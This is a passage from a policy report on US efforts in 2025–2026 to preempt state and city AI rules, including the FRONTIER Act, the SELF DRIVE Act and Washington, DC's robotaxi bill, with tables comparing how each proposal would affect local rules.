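State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed in Congress.

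### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A draft had leaked on 20 November, and the effort had apparently paused before the signing, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

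The order did not itself cancel any law. Its text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to "State" laws throughout and never mentions cities or counties. That omission gives cities little protection, because courts apply federal preemption to local ordinances as they do to state statutes, and the task force could use the same arguments against either.

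The order also told the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state government's own purchasing and use of AI. Data-centre moratoria and bans like San Francisco's therefore resemble the state laws that the president excluded from the proposal, although the order mentions only states.

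Agencies have since tried to give the order legal effect. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's act, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

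### Bills on AI developers

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the ban also covered local governments. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer who supports federal safety rules, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

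On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states and their political subdivisions from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or the reporting of incidents. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It targets state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

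The FRONTIER Act would leave most city rules in place, because it expressly preserves the power to regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. It limits whom cities can regulate, whereas a clause that lets cities regulate a technology but not ban it limits how strict their rules can be. Portland could therefore keep its total ban on face recognition in shops, but could not order the maker of an advanced model to report a near-disaster.

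The line between developers and users is less clear for a company that is both. Waymo trains its own driving models and also runs the cars. Under the bill, only a company that is "solely a deployer" escapes the definition of a developer. The incident-reporting area includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Read literally, that could cover a city rule requiring Waymo to report each time a car passes a stopped school bus, which would give Waymo an argument against the rule that it does not have today. A court would probably still uphold the rule, because the provision's heading refers to "frontier AI", the most advanced models, and because requiring reports on cars in service regulates use.

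The table applies the July text, the 2025 moratorium and a permit-but-not-prohibit clause written for the technology in question. The results are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these combinations.

| Local rule | Permit-but-not-prohibit clause | 2025 moratorium | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on its own use of face recognition | Probably survives | Unclear | Survives |
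| Portland's ban on face recognition in shops | Struck down | Struck down | Survives |
| San Francisco's ban on rent software that uses private data | Probably survives | Probably struck down | Survives |
| New York City's audits of hiring software | Survives | Struck down | Survives |
| One-year pause on data centres | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |
| Cap on a robotaxi fleet | Depends on the number | Struck down | Survives |

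The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government a stop order with time limits, which cities lack. The commerce secretary could suspend an advanced model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have 14 days to respond to a company's request to lift it. These limits would work equally well for a city's order against a robotaxi service.

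The sponsors have since moved away from full preemption. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a new summary of the bill calling for "floor preemption", or minimum-standard preemption, under which more protective state laws would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden, Broadband Breakfast reported. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require faster incident reports but fewer audits than the bill does, and the bill would need a way to compare the two sets of rules.

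### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 is the federal proposal closest to a law that lets cities regulate a technology but not ban it. It would preempt state or local rules "prohibiting the deployment of autonomous passenger vehicles", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. If Congress passed it, states would be in the position that Illinois put Chicago in.

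States would then face the same arguments over wording. A state that required a human operator in every car, as a rival bill in Minnesota would have done, would have to show that it had not banned driverless service. Waymo could challenge California's freeway order as a prohibition on part of the road network, and California would reply that it had only restricted one company until the company fixed a fault. Texas cities would gain nothing, because a federal rule against bans would not stop a state from taking away its cities' power to regulate.

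The House transport committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of its five-year, $580 billion bill on roads and transit, described in the National Association of Counties' *NACo Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill does include a section on automated trucks that, the Eno Center reports, would let a federal agency override state laws stricter than federal rules. This is the reverse of minimum-standard preemption. The Eno Center thought action on passenger cars unlikely before the new Congress, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption.

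State and local governments jointly oppose such limits. In the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, groups representing governors, legislators, mayors, cities and counties accept that the federal government should regulate how manufacturers design and build vehicles. But they want state and local governments to keep control over how vehicles operate on their roads, including the authority to "act decisively against imminent public safety hazards". Governors and mayors agree here because Congress threatens the authority of both. The groups do not ask the many states that have overridden their cities to give any of that authority back.

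### Washington, DC, sets its terms

Washington, DC, is not part of any state, so its council, subject to Congress, makes laws that elsewhere would be divided between a state legislature and a city. Automated vehicles may not operate there without a driver. The council can therefore still refuse robotaxis, and a bill by Councilmember Charles Allen would set the terms for allowing them.

Allen's bill would create permits for commercial service, cap the number of vehicles and tax the miles they drive. The revenue would go partly to a fund for affected workers and partly to the regional transit agency. The bill is also meant to spread the service fairly across the District.

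A tax on miles has an advantage over a fee per ride because it also covers the miles a car drives empty. If the tax is 10 cents a mile and a robotaxi drives three miles to collect a passenger who travels five, the company owes 80 cents, including 30 cents for the empty miles. An 80-cent fee per ride would raise the same amount but give the company no reason to park its cars closer to passengers.

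At a hearing on 13 July 2026, industry witnesses generally supported the bill but worried that its caps and tax would hold the service back, according to the Eno Center. Companies in Texas do not need to accept either. In Washington, the alternative to the bill is a law that keeps driverless cars out, so the bill is an improvement for the companies even with the caps and tax. If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act and barred such laws, the council could still try to impose a tax and caps, but the companies would have much less reason to agree.

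Uber and Lyft asked for wording in the bill that would expressly let automated cars provide rides on their existing networks, while Waymo and Tesla thought it unnecessary. Some disabled witnesses supported the cars because rideshare drivers turn away passengers with guide dogs, while others feared that, without firm requirements, the new services would be as inaccessible as the old ones.

Allen sees an advantage in being a "second mover" that learns from cities where robotaxis already run. That works only if those cities can collect evidence, but in most of them the state decides what companies must report.

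### After the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a law preempting state and local AI rules nor the SELF DRIVE Act. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of the House.

| Proposal | Reaches local rules | What it would block | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
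| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Yes, by name | Nearly all rules aimed at AI | Full preemption |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Mentions only states | Nothing directly; relies on lawsuits and funding | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes | Rules on AI development, for three years | Full preemption of one subject |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, by name | New duties for developers in three areas | Full preemption of those areas |
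| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | Probably | Weaker rules than the federal ones | Minimum-standard preemption |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Yes | Bans on automated passenger vehicles | Close to a permit-but-not-prohibit clause |

A Senate draft bill reported in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

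The technology industry still wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that differing state rules cost small businesses most and could make some services leave a state. The cost argument is stronger for software than for robotaxis, because a hiring program is the same product everywhere, while a robotaxi company has to learn each city's streets anyway. If 100 cities each required their own $20,000 annual bias audit, a supplier operating in all of them would pay $2 million a year, which a large company could absorb but a start-up could not. Cities could cut much of that cost by accepting one another's audits.

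Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety and would leave to Congress catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed a three-year preemption period because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, would accept a national law if it matched the strongest state protections. None of the three positions, as Keith reports them, gives cities a role of their own.

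In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation than the president will sign. House Democrats can block another broad moratorium, and the president can veto a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. While this deadlock lasts, state legislatures will be the main limit on cities that want to ban rent-setting software or keep robotaxis out.
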